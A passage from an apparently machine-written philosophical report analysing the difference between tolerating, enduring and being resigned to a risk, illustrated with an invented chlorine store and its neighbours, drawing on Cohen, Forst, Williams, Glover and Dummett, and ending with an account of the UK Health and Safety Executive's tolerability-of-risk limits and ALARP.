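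Spending is harder to fake, because it means giving up something else. When the operator of the chlorine store pays for a second valve, it reduces part of the risk, which is some evidence that it would also like to be rid of the rest. The amount spent matters less than what the money could have bought instead. A large company can spend a million pounds on safety without giving up anything it would miss, but a parish council that puts off mending its roof to buy gas alarms clearly objects to the risk from gas.

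The clearest sign of whether people are indifferent is how they respond when the risk grows, since this comes closest to Lillehammer's definition. If the chance of a leak doubles and the directors think, feel and act as before, they were indifferent in every way that matters. But people may respond to something other than the risk. Lillehammer imagines someone who ignores another person's sadness, and would still ignore it if asked for help, but would attend to it for a suitable fee. He seems to care only about the fee. Likewise, directors who order repairs only after the insurer raises its premium may care only about the premium. Their response if the valves got worse while the premium stayed the same would be stronger evidence.

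Someone can object without showing any of these signs, so their absence is weaker evidence than their presence. Rosa would show none of them, though she objects to the store as strongly as anyone on the street.

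## Does the speaker believe the risk could be stopped? Toleration and resignation

Rosa isn't tolerating the chlorine store, because she is sure that nobody could get it moved. But suppose she is wrong, and the council can close the store and probably would if enough residents asked. Or suppose Tom is wrong, because the council years ago signed away its right to close the store. Whether these mistakes affect who is tolerating the store depends on what sort of power toleration requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

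### Real power, believed power and power nobody would use

Churchill thinks that people can tolerate something only if they are actually able to suppress or disrupt it. Cohen disagrees, and names Raphael and Hans Oberdiek as sharing Churchill's view. The view fits the case of a woman whom the police are holding back from a march she hates. If she would break it up as soon as they let go, she isn't tolerating it. But the view also implies that Tom stopped tolerating the store on the day the council signed away its right, although he never heard about it and kept holding back exactly as before.

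Another philosopher, Jeff Jordan, agrees with Cohen that believing one could interfere is enough for toleration. Cohen's main example is Maria, whose colleague Tina comes to work late. Maria dislikes the lateness and thinks she can dismiss Tina for it, but on principle she doesn't. In fact, only Helen can dismiss anyone. Cohen says that Maria is tolerating the lateness at eleven o'clock, when Tina walks in late and Maria lets it go, because Maria still believes she could act. If she learns at noon that only Helen could have acted, from then on she is merely enduring it.

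Maria's case helps us choose between the two accounts, and Cohen seems right about it. Whatever Helen's contract says, Maria decided at eleven whether to interfere, and she could have told us her reasons. The woman at the march doesn't help us choose, because she knows that the police are holding her and so has neither the power to interfere nor the belief that she has it.

We need to know who could really have ended a risk to explain why it persists. Tina would have kept her job whatever Maria decided, so she has Helen to thank for it. If Tom never had any power over the store, his scruples aren't the reason it is still there. But to find out someone's attitude to the risk, we need to know what they thought they could do.

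The power doesn't have to be legitimate. Cohen points out that two prison inmates can tolerate each other's activities even when neither has any right to stop the other, as long as each thinks he could do it by force. So Rosa doesn't lack power just because no law gives her a say. She could park her car across the gates of the store, though she thinks this would only hold up the lorries for a morning. If she refrains because she thinks it would be wrong, she is tolerating that morning's deliveries, but she is still enduring the store itself because she doesn't think she could stop it.

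Rainer Forst, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on toleration, gives a third account. He agrees that people who put up with something only because they can't stop it aren't tolerating it. But, citing Williams, he denies that people must be able to stop something in order to tolerate it. A minority too weak to suppress anybody can still be tolerant if it holds that it wouldn't suppress others even if it had the power.

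Suppose a fifth neighbour, Agnes, hates the store and agrees with Rosa that nobody could move it, but says she wouldn't go against the public inquiry even if she could. On Forst's account, Agnes is tolerant and Rosa, who would close the store at once if she could, isn't.

Cohen considers this view, without naming Forst, and concedes that it may be correct, but he thinks "I wouldn't interfere even if I could" is much easier to say than to explain. His worry is that toleration requires an intention to hold back, and it is hard to see how anyone could intend to hold back from something she knows she can't do. He compares this to intending to jump 30 feet in the air or walk through a solid wall.

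The comparison isn't quite fair to Agnes, who doesn't claim to be doing the impossible. She may intend to leave the store open if she ever gets the power to close it. People often form conditional intentions like this about things they don't expect to happen, such as winning the lottery. Still, Cohen seems right that she isn't holding back from anything now. He suggests describing such a person as having a tolerant disposition, and Forst's example is also about what makes a minority tolerant, so their views are closer than they look. Both could say that Agnes has a tolerant attitude and that she is enduring the store.

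We should be careful about taking her word for it, however. Forst describes a kind of toleration between groups of roughly equal power, who leave one another alone because they prefer peace to conflict. His example is the Augsburg treaty of 1555, which let Catholic and Lutheran rulers in Germany live side by side. He warns that if the balance of power shifts, the stronger group may see no reason to remain tolerant. Even groups that have been restraining themselves might stop, and Agnes has only predicted what she would do. We would learn more if she won a seat on the council.

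### When "we can't" means "we won't pay"

People with money or authority also say they can't do anything about a risk, but they often mean that they don't like what they would have to give up to reduce it.

Suppose the people in the village downstream say they can't build a flood wall. It would cost £6 million, or £20,000 for each of the 300 households. They could perhaps raise the money if everyone remortgaged, but many would lose their homes, and it would be pedantic to tell them that they have chosen to live with floods. Now suppose the directors of the waterworks, which makes a profit of £50 million a year, say they can't afford a third valve costing £200,000. The waterworks can afford it, and "can't" here means that the directors would rather spend the money on something else.

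Cohen describes a parent who leaves a child's smoking alone because stopping it isn't "worth the effort". Cohen says that this parent isn't tolerating the smoking, and groups him with a parent who thinks nothing can be done and one who doesn't care. For judging who is responsible for a risk, it's better to distinguish these parents. The one who thinks nothing can be done is resigned. The one who can't be bothered isn't resigned, because he knows he could do something, but he isn't tolerating the smoking either, because he has no principle for holding back. Much of what people call accepting a risk is probably like this. They mind the risk a bit and know how to stop it, but don't think stopping it is worth what it would take.

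We can test whether cost is what stops people by imagining that somebody else pays. If a charity offered to build the wall for free, villagers who simply couldn't afford it should accept. If they refuse because the wall would spoil the view, cost was not the only obstacle. Their recent spending is also evidence. A district council that spent £6 million on a swimming pool last year had the money for the wall. The pool may have been the better choice, since it could save more lives, but the council chose not to build the wall rather than being unable to afford it.

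There is no exact price above which "we can't" becomes a fair description. In unclear cases, a speaker can at least state the price. If people hear "We could end this risk for £6 million and have decided not to", they know what to argue about, whereas hearing "Nothing can be done" discourages them from arguing at all.

Stopping the risk may also harm someone other than the speaker. The operator of the chlorine store might say that it can't shut the store because the town would then have no safe drinking water. That is a serious, perhaps decisive, reason to keep the store open. But it applies only if the operator is able to shut the store.

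Sometimes "I can't" expresses a principle. Tom might say, "I can't go behind the inquiry's back." Cohen discusses a similar case, in which Albert tries to talk his sister out of an abortion and then stands aside when she leaves for the clinic. Somebody might say that Albert couldn't stop her because he had no moral right to. Cohen replies that people can still do what they have no moral right to do, unless something compels them to do what morality requires. So "I can't, because it would be wrong" isn't resignation, and it is usually a good sign of toleration because the speaker has told us her principle.

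Legal limits are harder to interpret. When a safety inspector says that the law doesn't let her close a plant, she may mean that the guards would ignore her order, in which case she has no power to close it. She may mean that she could close it but would lose her job. Or she may mean that she respects the limits Parliament set, although she thinks she could bluff the manager into closing the plant. In that last case, she could be tolerating the risk.

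### Wrongly believing that nothing can be done

A councillor might tell the residents that he can do nothing because only the national government can close the chlorine store, when in fact the council can.

He may have misread the law. If so, he is resigned, because he believes what he is saying. He is Maria's opposite, since he has a power he doesn't know about. He could still be at fault for not checking, because it was his job, unlike Rosa's, to ask the council's lawyer.

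Or he may have avoided asking the lawyer because he suspected she would say the council could close the store. He would then have to disappoint either the residents or the waterworks, a choice he is spared if the council is powerless. Calling him merely resigned would be too generous, since he is like the prison official in the Supreme Court's example who won't let anyone tell him about the shared needle. But he isn't tolerating the store either, because he dodged finding out whether he could close it rather than deciding on principle not to.

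It is difficult to tell this kind of self-deception from an honest mistake, and the councillor may not be able to tell either. One clue is how people take good news. When Rosa hears that the council can close the store after all, she will be delighted, and then furious that nobody told her. A councillor who has been hiding behind his powerlessness will start looking for reasons why the lawyer's advice doesn't apply. (This works best early on. Experiments suggest that people make their peace with what seems certain, so after some years a resigned person may no longer want the news.)

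The third possibility is that he is lying and knows the council could act. Then he isn't resigned. He has made a decision and is hiding it, and whether he tolerates the store depends on why he made it.

An honest mistake may not excuse the person who made it. In *Bringing About the Past*, the philosopher Michael Dummett (1964) cites Thomas Aquinas's condition that ignorance excuses a person for doing wrong only if he wouldn't have done it had he known better. Suppose that residents had a duty to object to the store. Rosa's ignorance would excuse her, because she would have gone to the council offices the next morning had she known the truth. A councillor who would have found some other reason to do nothing can't use his misreading of the law as an excuse, even if it was sincere.

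People can also make themselves powerless to stop a risk. Suppose that in March the council signs a contract that guarantees the operator thirty years on the site. When a resident complains in April, the council replies that it can't close the store, which is true and which every councillor may believe. But Cohen's example of Maria at eleven and at noon suggests that we should ask whether they believed they could stop the risk at a particular time. The councillors are resigned in April, but they had a choice in March. If they objected to the risk then, we should look at why they signed, because otherwise anyone could present their own decision as a misfortune once it was too late to reverse. We would likewise look at why a company borrowed so much that it can no longer afford to stop.

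### The bomb with your number on it

Some people have an argument for doing nothing that would apply to any risk at all. Dummett describes one that was popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. The siren sounds and a man sets off for the air-raid shelter. A fatalist, who thinks it is pointless to do anything in order to affect what happens later, tells him not to bother:

1. Either you are going to be killed in this raid or you aren't.
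2. If you are, any precautions you take won't work.
3. If you aren't, any precautions you take are unnecessary.
4. So there is no point in taking precautions.

People applied the argument even to individual bombs. They reasoned that a bomb was either going to kill you or it wasn't, so going to the shelter wouldn't help in either case. Rosa could likewise argue that the store is either going to leak or it isn't, so campaigning against it would be either useless or unnecessary.

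The argument contains a mistake, but it's surprisingly hard to say where. Some philosophers reject the first step because they think statements about the future aren't yet true or false. Dummett grants the first two steps and finds the mistake in the third, which depends on how we understand the word "if".

Suppose the man is in fact going to survive. The fatalist infers that he will survive even if he takes no precautions. Dummett is willing to allow this, on an undemanding reading of "if". Logicians often use such a reading, on which "if A, then B" is true whenever B is true, and also whenever A is false. But on that reading, both of these statements can be true at once:

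- If you take no precautions, you won't be killed.
- If you take no precautions, you will be killed.

Although the two statements sound contradictory, both are true if the man takes precautions, because the "if" part of each is then false. For his precautions to be effective, he must survive if he takes them and die if he doesn't. The second statement is that he will die if he doesn't, and the first doesn't rule this out. So the fatalist can't conclude from the man's survival that the shelter made no difference, since the man may survive because he is going to the shelter.

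In *Logical fatalism and causal nihilism*, Berkovski argues that fatalists of this kind must also accept an even less plausible view, that nothing causes anything.

Refuting the fatalist doesn't prove that the shelter works. Its roof might be too thin, and the man would then be right to doubt it, but he would have to inspect the roof to find out, whereas fatalism concludes that the shelter is useless without any inspection. Rosa actually gave up because of her low opinion of the council. That opinion could be correct, but saying "what will be, will be" gives her no further reason to give up.

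Dummett also points out that if I have good grounds for predicting that something won't happen, I can't consistently believe that I'm able to make it happen. This helps in interpreting people who call a risk inevitable. When Rosa says that the store will never close, she implies that she can't close it. But Dummett distinguishes such predictions from what people know about the future because they intend it. A woman may know that she won't go out tonight because she has decided to stay in, and this is no evidence that she is unable to go out.

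The head of the waterworks, like Rosa, might say that the store will never close. But he knows this mainly because he has decided not to close it, so we shouldn't mistake his announcement for resignation. When people say that something will happen whatever anyone does, we should check whether they are the ones doing it.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

A more respectable reason for giving up is that other people will create the risk anyway. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research. But he says, correctly, that if he turns the job down, someone else will take it. Glover notes that almost any wrong could be excused like this,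 since somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer. Most of us don't take the argument seriously in such cases, yet it is hard to refute if we judge actions by their consequences. (AI companies use it too.)

The scientist isn't resigned about what he does. By saying "if I don't", he concedes that he could refuse. He claims to be powerless over whether his country gets its weapons, but someone can be powerless over that and still have complete power over his own part in it.

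Glover distinguishes the scientist's argument from a weaker one, that my part is too small to matter. Sometimes my part only seems too small because the problem is so large. I may despair and do nothing at the thought that millions will stay hungry whatever I do, but saving one life is as important as it would be if nobody else needed saving.

In other cases a person's contribution really is tiny. During a power shortage, one household that leaves its heater on might lengthen everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody could notice. Glover thinks this harm still counts, and he uses a story to show why. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No villager can notice the loss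 of a single bean, so each bandit goes home believing that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have again lost their lunch.

To avoid this conclusion, Glover proposes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. If a hundred actions together make a noticeable difference, each does a hundredth of the harm. Voting is different, because a candidate with 998 votes loses to one with 1,000, and one more vote wouldn't change that. Most of the risks in this report's street are more like the beans than the votes. Each extra tank or lorry makes a leak slightly more likely, so a firm that adds one can't say that it adds no danger.

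### Five firms

Pointing to the size of his contribution doesn't answer the scientist, though, because he claims that somebody else would make it if he didn't. Judging that argument takes some arithmetic.

Suppose that five firms drive chlorine through a town, and that together they create a 10% chance of a disastrous leak over the next thirty years. Each firm adds 2 percentage points. (Five independent 2% chances actually come to about 9.6%, but we can ignore this.) One firm is thinking of giving up the trade. If it does, there is a probability \(p\) that a rival with older lorries will take its place and add 3 points. Leaving removes 2 points for certain and adds 3 with probability \(p\), so the expected change in the risk, in percentage points, is

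$$-2 + 3p.$$

On average, the firm's leaving raises the town's risk by 0.4 points if \(p\) is 0.8. It lowers the risk by 0.5 points if \(p\) is 0.5, and makes no difference if \(p\) is 2/3.

So the replacement argument can be sound, but only if the rival would be worse than the firm as well as likely enough to come. If the rival's lorries also added 2 points, the expected change in risk from leaving would be \(-2 + 2p\), which is never above zero. Leaving would then reduce the expected risk, or leave it unchanged if a replacement were certain. If the rival would be slightly worse and add 2.5 points, the firm has to be more than 80% sure of being replaced to show that staying makes the town safer. Its directors have an obvious motive to overestimate both the chance of a rival and how bad the rival's lorries are.

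Glover discusses a case from Williams in which both numbers are about as favourable to the argument as they could be. Soldiers in a small South American town are about to shoot twenty captives, but they tell a foreign visitor that if he shoots one, they will free the other nineteen. If he refuses, the soldiers will certainly shoot all twenty, which is twenty times as many people as he would kill. Williams thinks it isn't obvious that the visitor should accept. Glover is more inclined to think he should, and he suspects people who refuse of avoiding guilt themselves while others suffer for it. The townspeople would have a similar objection to a haulage firm that left when \(p\) was 0.8 because it didn't want to be responsible for the leak itself.

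Few firms are in the visitor's position, however, partly because a firm can affect \(p\), while the visitor can't affect what the soldiers will do. Glover replies to the scientist mainly by pointing to the side effects of refusing. Someone who turns down weapons work on principle may make it slightly less respectable among his colleagues. He can also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite, and spend his career on something useful. Several refusals may set off what Glover calls a spiral, as when a few people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too, and the price falls further. If one firm leaves the chlorine trade and says publicly that the lorries are too dangerous, insurers may raise their prices and possible rivals may reconsider entering. If it leaves quietly, though, its exit may just show rivals a gap in the market. Glover admits that side effects don't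 always settle the matter, since an unknown scientist with a large family and no other job offers may influence nobody by refusing.

Glover finds little force in the popular reply to the replacement argument, "What if everybody did that?" He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question leads to a different answer only if we describe the action incompletely. A complete description would say that the scientist is working on chemical weapons when someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. If everybody in exactly that position did the same, there would be no more weapons than before. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous. A country that faces armed rivals might reason that everyone ought to disarm, disarm alone, and be destroyed.

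As the popular reply suggests, the firm's calculation leaves out the five firms' joint power, meaning power that several agents have if they act together and none has by itself. If all five stopped and nobody replaced them, the risk would fall by 10 points, to zero. One firm can be resigned to the total, because it can't remove 10 points alone. It can't be resigned in the same way to its own 2 points, which it could withdraw tomorrow, even if a rival then added 3. It may also believe that it shares the power to end the whole risk.

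The possible rivals make the five firms' joint power harder to use. If one rival is waiting to replace a single firm, several may be waiting to replace all five. The power to end the risk would then belong to a larger group, such as the five firms and a council that can refuse licences to newcomers.

Cohen's condition is about what one agent believes she can do, so it isn't obvious how it applies to joint power. The simplest answer is that a firm has the power to try. It could offer to stop if the other four stopped too, which would avoid the mistake of the country that disarmed alone, or it could ask the council for a ban that covered everyone. If its directors object to the risk and think such an offer would have a fair chance, but on principle don't make it, they could be tolerating the whole 10%. If they are convinced that the others would refuse, they are resigned to everything except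 their own share.

The boards could easily be wrong about each other. Suppose every firm would stop if the rest did, but each assumes the other four would never agree. All five boards are then sincerely resigned to a risk they would all like to end, and they will stay resigned until one asks the others whether they would stop.

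## Why does the speaker hold back, and where would they stop?

Tom objects to the chlorine store and believes he could get it closed, but suppose he leaves it alone for a different reason. The waterworks may have quietly offered him a job, or he may be about to move away and hope that a leak will ruin the company's chairman, whom he loathes. He would behave just as before, but it would be odd to say he was tolerating the risk. This is why Cohen counts holding back as toleration only when people do it on principle.

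### Good and bad reasons

Cohen explains the condition with his example of the child who smokes. Most parents who found out would try to talk the child out of it, and if that failed, they would have to decide whether to go further. A parent who goes no further because he wants the child to grow into an adult who runs her own life is tolerating the smoking. A parent who can't be bothered to stop her also leaves her free to smoke, but not for her sake.

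Peter Gardner, whom Cohen quotes, describes a man who sees someone doing something wicked and could stop him. The man objects but deliberately holds back, because he believes that if the wrongdoer carries on, he will suffer far worse than anything the man could do to him. Cohen thinks this clearly isn't toleration, perhaps because the man values another person's pain. Cohen also rules out a second version, in which the man holds back because interfering would be bad for himself.

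Some definitions of toleration don't include a test of the person's reasons for holding back. Engelen and Nys start from one by John Horton, which requires only that a person disapproves of some conduct, could interfere with it and deliberately doesn't. Gardner's man meets this definition, and so does a haulage firm that notices a crack in a rival's chlorine tank and keeps quiet because a leak would put the rival out of business. Cohen's condition excludes the firm, which seems right, but he then has to say which reasons are good enough.

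He is confident that two reasons qualify: respect for the other party, and a belief that not interfering is itself valuable. Valuing non-interference as a means to something else can also qualify, but only for some ends, and he admits that he can't list them all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* also suggests reasons such as kindness, the wish to teach, the hope that others will treat us the same way, and modesty about our own judgement. The reasons it rules out include fear, weakness of will, profit and self-interest.

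### Reasons for leaving a risk alone

Philosophers worked out these lists mainly for opinions and ways of life, and some of the reasons are weaker when applied to risks.

Respect for other people's choices is the strongest reason to hold back when those who choose the risk are also the ones it could hurt. A man who hates his sister's climbing could hide her ropes, but he has a good reason not to. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that forcing people to do anything could be justified only to prevent harm to others, and a climber may harm nobody but herself. A leak from the chlorine store, however, would poison people who never chose the risk, such as Nora. So Tom can't just say that the chlorine is the operator's own business. He needs another reason to hold back, and his is the way the town reached its decision.

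In *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?*, Williams separates two attitudes a tolerant person might have towards a way of life she finds disgusting. She might think that it is nobody's business to make the other person change, or perhaps even to persuade him. Or she might think that we should do everything we decently can to persuade him and to discourage others from copying him, but that the state shouldn't use its power against him. Tom's attitude is closer to the second. He can write to the newspaper about the store every week and warn families not to buy houses nearby. He refuses only to pressure the council to close it.

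Philosophers disagree about whether someone who refrains from interfering in order to promote peace is tolerating. Cohen says most people would think so. Williams denies that a group is tolerating another when it holds back only because the balance of power between them is too unstable to disturb. Cohen seems to take both sides, since earlier in the same chapter he describes living with others "for the sake of peace" as a kind of resignation.

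The disagreement may come from using one word for two motives. Tom is tolerating the store if he drops his campaign because the last one set families against each other and he doesn't want to do that to the town again. If he drops it because he expects somebody to slash his tyres, he is just afraid. To tell which, we can ask whether he would still hold back if he were certain to win and nobody could retaliate.

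Interfering can also do harm, and whether holding back counts as tolerance depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that if the council closed the store, the waterworks would keep its chlorine in a dozen sheds with worse valves. A councillor who leaves the store open for this reason has chosen the smallest danger available, so she isn't putting up with any danger that closing the store would remove. Now suppose that a ban would work, but only if inspectors could search every house and farm in the district without warning. A councillor who decides against the ban to spare people the searches is tolerating the risk, because she could have reduced the danger and chose not to on principle.

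Cohen suggests that a state might tolerate smoking as a policy because it had found this to be the best way to reduce smoking. He treats states differently from individuals, but "tolerating" still seems the wrong word, because a government that adopts a policy as the best way to reduce smoking is fighting smoking.

The last reason to hold back is the wish to learn. Mill argued that society learns even from false opinions, and he also defended unconventional "experiments in living". A town might let the waterworks try out a new kind of tank to see how it performs. But we can refute a false opinion without hurting anybody, whereas the town might learn that the tank is unsafe only when it leaks. Anyone who gives this reason has to learn from the trial, so she should be able to say who is taking the readings, what result would end the trial and when it will finish. When the trial is over, she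 will have learned what she wanted to know and will need another reason to hold back.

### Why put up with what one thinks wrong?

Even the best of these reasons are puzzling. Williams begins his chapter in Heyd's collection by saying that toleration seems both necessary and impossible. We need it only when we find other people's beliefs or ways of life deeply unacceptable, and then it is hard to see how we could accept them. Forst (2017), in *Toleration and Democracy*, describes a version of this puzzle in which the reasons for objecting and for tolerating are both moral, so it seems morally right to tolerate what is morally wrong.

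The puzzle is at least as hard for risks. Tom thinks the store could kill everybody on his street. If he really minds, why should he let a public inquiry stop him? If he does let it stop him, perhaps he doesn't mind very much.

Williams answers that the tolerant person values the independence of the people who hold the belief she rejects, and needn't see any good in the belief's survival. Her two values conflict, which is uncomfortable but isn't a contradiction. Similarly, Tom values living in a town that can settle an argument and keep it settled. He sees nothing good in the danger, and he can value such a town without thinking the gas any less poisonous.

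Other philosophers separate the two kinds of reason too. *The Contours of Toleration* traces respect and disapproval to two perspectives from which the same person evaluates things. The Internet Encyclopedia contrasts our immediate reactions with our commitment to more general principles, which are supposed to prevail when the two conflict. Heyd goes further and denies that the tolerant person weighs the two sets of reasons against each other. He sees toleration as a switch of attention from the act to the person.

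For risks, weighing seems closer to what people have to do. Tom has to keep paying attention to the chlorine so that he notices if the danger grows. Heyd accepts that we should sometimes turn our attention back to the act, for instance when it is especially harmful, but someone has to keep watching the harm to know when to do this.

Cohen's quicker reply to the puzzle is that calling something toleration leaves open whether anyone should do it. This removes the apparent contradiction, but Tom still has to decide what to do.

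### When the benefits are the reason

People who live with a risk most often say that it is worth it. This is the hardest reason to classify, because the benefits and the danger may be of the same kind. Suppose (the figures are invented) that disinfecting the water prevents ten deaths a year from disease, and that the store's expected toll is 0.02 deaths a year. Anyone can subtract one from the other:

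$$10 - 0.02 = 9.98 \text{ lives saved a year.}$$

A director of the waterworks who has done this calculation may feel that she has nothing left to tolerate. She favours the store, danger included, much as a patient favours an operation despite the small risk from the anaesthetic, and that looks like endorsement. Tom's case is different because he can't subtract his respect for the inquiry from the number of people who might die.

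But endorsement may not be the director's only attitude. She can endorse the store and deplore the danger, just as Cohen's gardener could prefer the deer to the garden and still tolerate the loss of her flowers. The sum favors keeping the store open, but it doesn't imply that the people who might die have stopped mattering.

We can tell whether the danger still matters to the director by watching what she does after the calculation. If she simply endorses the store, she will probably file the calculation and forget about it, but if she deplores the danger, she will keep asking whether the town could have clean water without the chlorine.

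Suppose she asks and learns that ultraviolet lamps would prevent 9.99 of the ten deaths, at the same cost and with no danger to the street. Keeping the chlorine would save 0.01 more lives a year than the lamps, but the chlorine store would cause an average of 0.02 deaths a year. The store is worth having if the alternative is untreated water, but not if the alternative is the lamps. People who defend a risk by its benefits often count everything the activity provides, when they should count only what they would lose by removing the danger.

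The director's reason must also count as a principle. Cohen says that peace is the right sort of reason, but that the aesthetic value a person gets from leaving the deer alone doesn't seem to be. He doesn't explain the difference, but it may depend on who benefits. A director who keeps the store because it earns her a bonus is acting out of self-interest, which the Internet Encyclopedia also excludes as a reason. One who keeps it because the townspeople need safe water could be acting out of respect for them. (Whether she is entitled to trade their water against the neighbours' safety is a separate question.) Forst allows merely pragmatic reasons for acceptance, so on his account the bonus might be enough.

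It seems better to keep the stricter standard. If any benefit is enough reason to hold back, then everyone who profits from a danger and faintly regrets it is tolerating it, and we can no longer distinguish them from people who hold back for someone else's sake.

### Where toleration stops

Forst calls the three components of toleration objection, acceptance and rejection, where rejection is the tolerator's reason for refusing to put up with something beyond a certain point. Together they draw two boundaries and mark off three realms, which for Tom might be:

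- What he agrees with: the town disinfects its drinking water.
- What he objects to but tolerates: the danger from the tank that the inquiry approved.
- What he won't tolerate: twice as much chlorine as the inquiry approved, or corroded valves upwind of a school.

Rosa puts the whole store in the third realm, but she has to endure it because she believes she can't enforce her limit. Ivan has no objection, so nothing about the store falls into the second or third realm for him.

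Tom could reach his limit in two ways. First, his reason for accepting the risk might stop applying. *Two stories about toleration* (Forst, 2010) places the limits of toleration where the reasons of acceptance "run out". Tom would reach that point if the operator doubled the stock without asking, even if the extra danger were slight. Second, the danger might become too serious. If the valves corroded, the inquiry's decision would still stand, but the threat to the school would outweigh it.

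People will miss the first way if they ask only how bad a risk would have to get. Suppose the inquiry approved the store on condition that the operator published its inspection reports, and the operator then stops. The chance of a leak may not have changed, but Tom could reasonably say that he is no longer willing to put up with the risk.

Forst leaves open which means of intervention would be appropriate once Tom reaches the limit. Tom shouldn't burn down the shed, but he might go to the council or to court.

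But suppose Tom can't think of anything that would make him act, not even more chlorine, worse valves or broken promises. It is then hard, though not impossible, to tell him from Ivan. A strict pacifist may hate an invasion and still refuse to fight however bad it gets, and Tom might believe just as strictly that nobody should ever go against a public inquiry. If so, he could tell us, and we could ask him to defend it. But few people hold a principle that strict about a chlorine store. More often, someone who can't name a limit has never thought about it or doesn't much mind the risk.

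Naming a limit helps only if the limit is definite. "We would act if the danger became unacceptable" means little more than "we would act when we thought we should". Tom does better if he names something other people can check, such as the number of tonnes in the tank or a failed inspection. Safety regulators put numbers on some of their limits. He also has to be able to act when the limit is reached. If he plans to object when the stock reaches 100 tonnes, but the council will sign its thirty-year contract at 80, he will be too late.

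People also move their limits. Suppose Tom says in spring that he will fight any plan to keep more than 50 tonnes of chlorine in the shed. In summer, when the stock reaches 55, he says 60, and by autumn he says 75. He may be able to give a good reason, such as a stronger tank that the operator has installed. If only the amount of chlorine has changed, we should stop believing that he has a limit.

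## How safety regulators decide that a risk is tolerable

A safety regulator can't keep its limits to itself or change them whenever it likes, as Tom can, because operators have to plan around them and the public should be able to check them. The best-known British attempt to write such limits down began with a nuclear power station.

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor the electricity industry wanted to build on the Suffolk coast. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety in Britain, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations is tolerable for workers and the public. He thought the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion, but that people had too little information to understand how nuclear safety worked. HSE published the guidelines in 1988 as *The tolerability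 of risk from nuclear power stations*. A second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, examined them closely, and HSE then revised them in 1992.

This was a new way of talking about industrial risk. HSE recalls that until then, most people in the field had treated the size of such risks as a matter for experts. Some experts said openly that the public only wanted to hear that there was no risk, and that discussing it would lead people to object to things they didn't really mind. These experts assumed the public was like Ivan, but people who have never heard the figures are more like Nora.

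### Tolerable, acceptable and refused

HSE distinguishes a "tolerable" risk from an "acceptable" one. It defines tolerating a risk as being willing to live with it to secure certain benefits, confident that it is being properly controlled. People who tolerate a risk don't regard it as negligible, and they keep it under review and reduce it further when and as far as they can. An acceptable risk is one they are prepared to take "pretty well as it is".

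A regulator applies the distinction through three tests:

- Refuse the risk altogether if it is too great, or if the outcome would be too terrible.
- Ask for no further precautions if the risk is already very small, or if somebody has made it so.
- If the risk falls between these, make the operator reduce it to the lowest practicable level, considering both the benefits of the activity and the cost of reducing the risk further.

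The last test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's later documents name the three regions of risk "unacceptable", "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable". The name "tolerable" is slightly misleading, because a risk in that region isn't tolerable until it is also ALARP.

### Where the numbers come from

The 1992 edition attaches figures to the boundaries. Each is one person's chance of dying in a year.

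| Yearly chance of death | What it marks | A comparison HSE gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear for much of their working lives | Miners at the coalface, offshore oil workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | A benchmark for new nuclear power stations | Dying in an accident at work in the safest industries |
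| 1 in 1,000,000 | The level below which safety improvements needn't go if they cost money | Being electrocuted at home |

To help readers picture the smallest figure, HSE points out that a pound of sugar contains about a million grains.

HSE set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 because it observed that this was about the most that substantial groups of workers in any British industry "ordinarily accepted". This is Starr's method, and it has the same weakness. Some miners may have weighed the danger against the pay, but others may have been resigned to the danger because there was no other work in the valley. HSE then set the public's limit at a tenth of the workers' limit. It noted that this happened to match the danger of the roads, but gave no calculation to justify the ratio.

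HSE could reply that it used the comparisons to inform a judgement. It warns that the same 1 in 1,000 chance from two hazards can mean different things to people, because they may dread one more or have less choice about facing it. The figure is also an upper limit, so HSE wasn't recommending that anyone else face as much risk as miners do.

Accidents that kill many people at once need a separate limit. HSE based its limit on the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger there, and ministers judged it barely tolerable after the operators had made improvements. In 2001, HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

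We can try this limit on the neighbours' chlorine store, which had an invented chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of a leak that would kill 200 people. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, advice for inspectors of major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, extends the limit by assuming that an accident four times as deadly has to be four times as rare:

$$\frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{50}{200} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}.$$

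The store is twice as dangerous as that, so Tom is tolerating a risk that a regulator could call intolerable. This isn't a contradiction, because the regulator's "intolerable" means that people shouldn't have to put up with the risk, and Tom, like Cohen's Joe, may be tolerating something he ought not to.

### From reactors to everything else

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme from nuclear power to every hazard that British health and safety law covers. It kept the three regions and the main figures but changed how much depends on the figures.

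First, a risk's place on the scale now depended on public concern as well as on each person's chance of dying. For example, the yearly chance of dying from gas at home was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is low enough to be broadly acceptable. But some landlords were saving money by skipping simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, in more danger than average. HSE therefore took firm enforcement action against gas risks.

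Second, HSE expected operators to start with good practice, whatever the estimated risk. Good practice meant the precautions that HSE already recognised as satisfying the law. HSE described its numerical limits as guidelines to interpret with common sense.

The definition also changed slightly between 1992 and 2001, from a risk that "we" are willing to live with to one that "society as a whole" is willing to live with. HSE added in 2001 that this doesn't mean everyone would agree to take the risk or have it imposed on them.

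### Working out what is reasonably practicable

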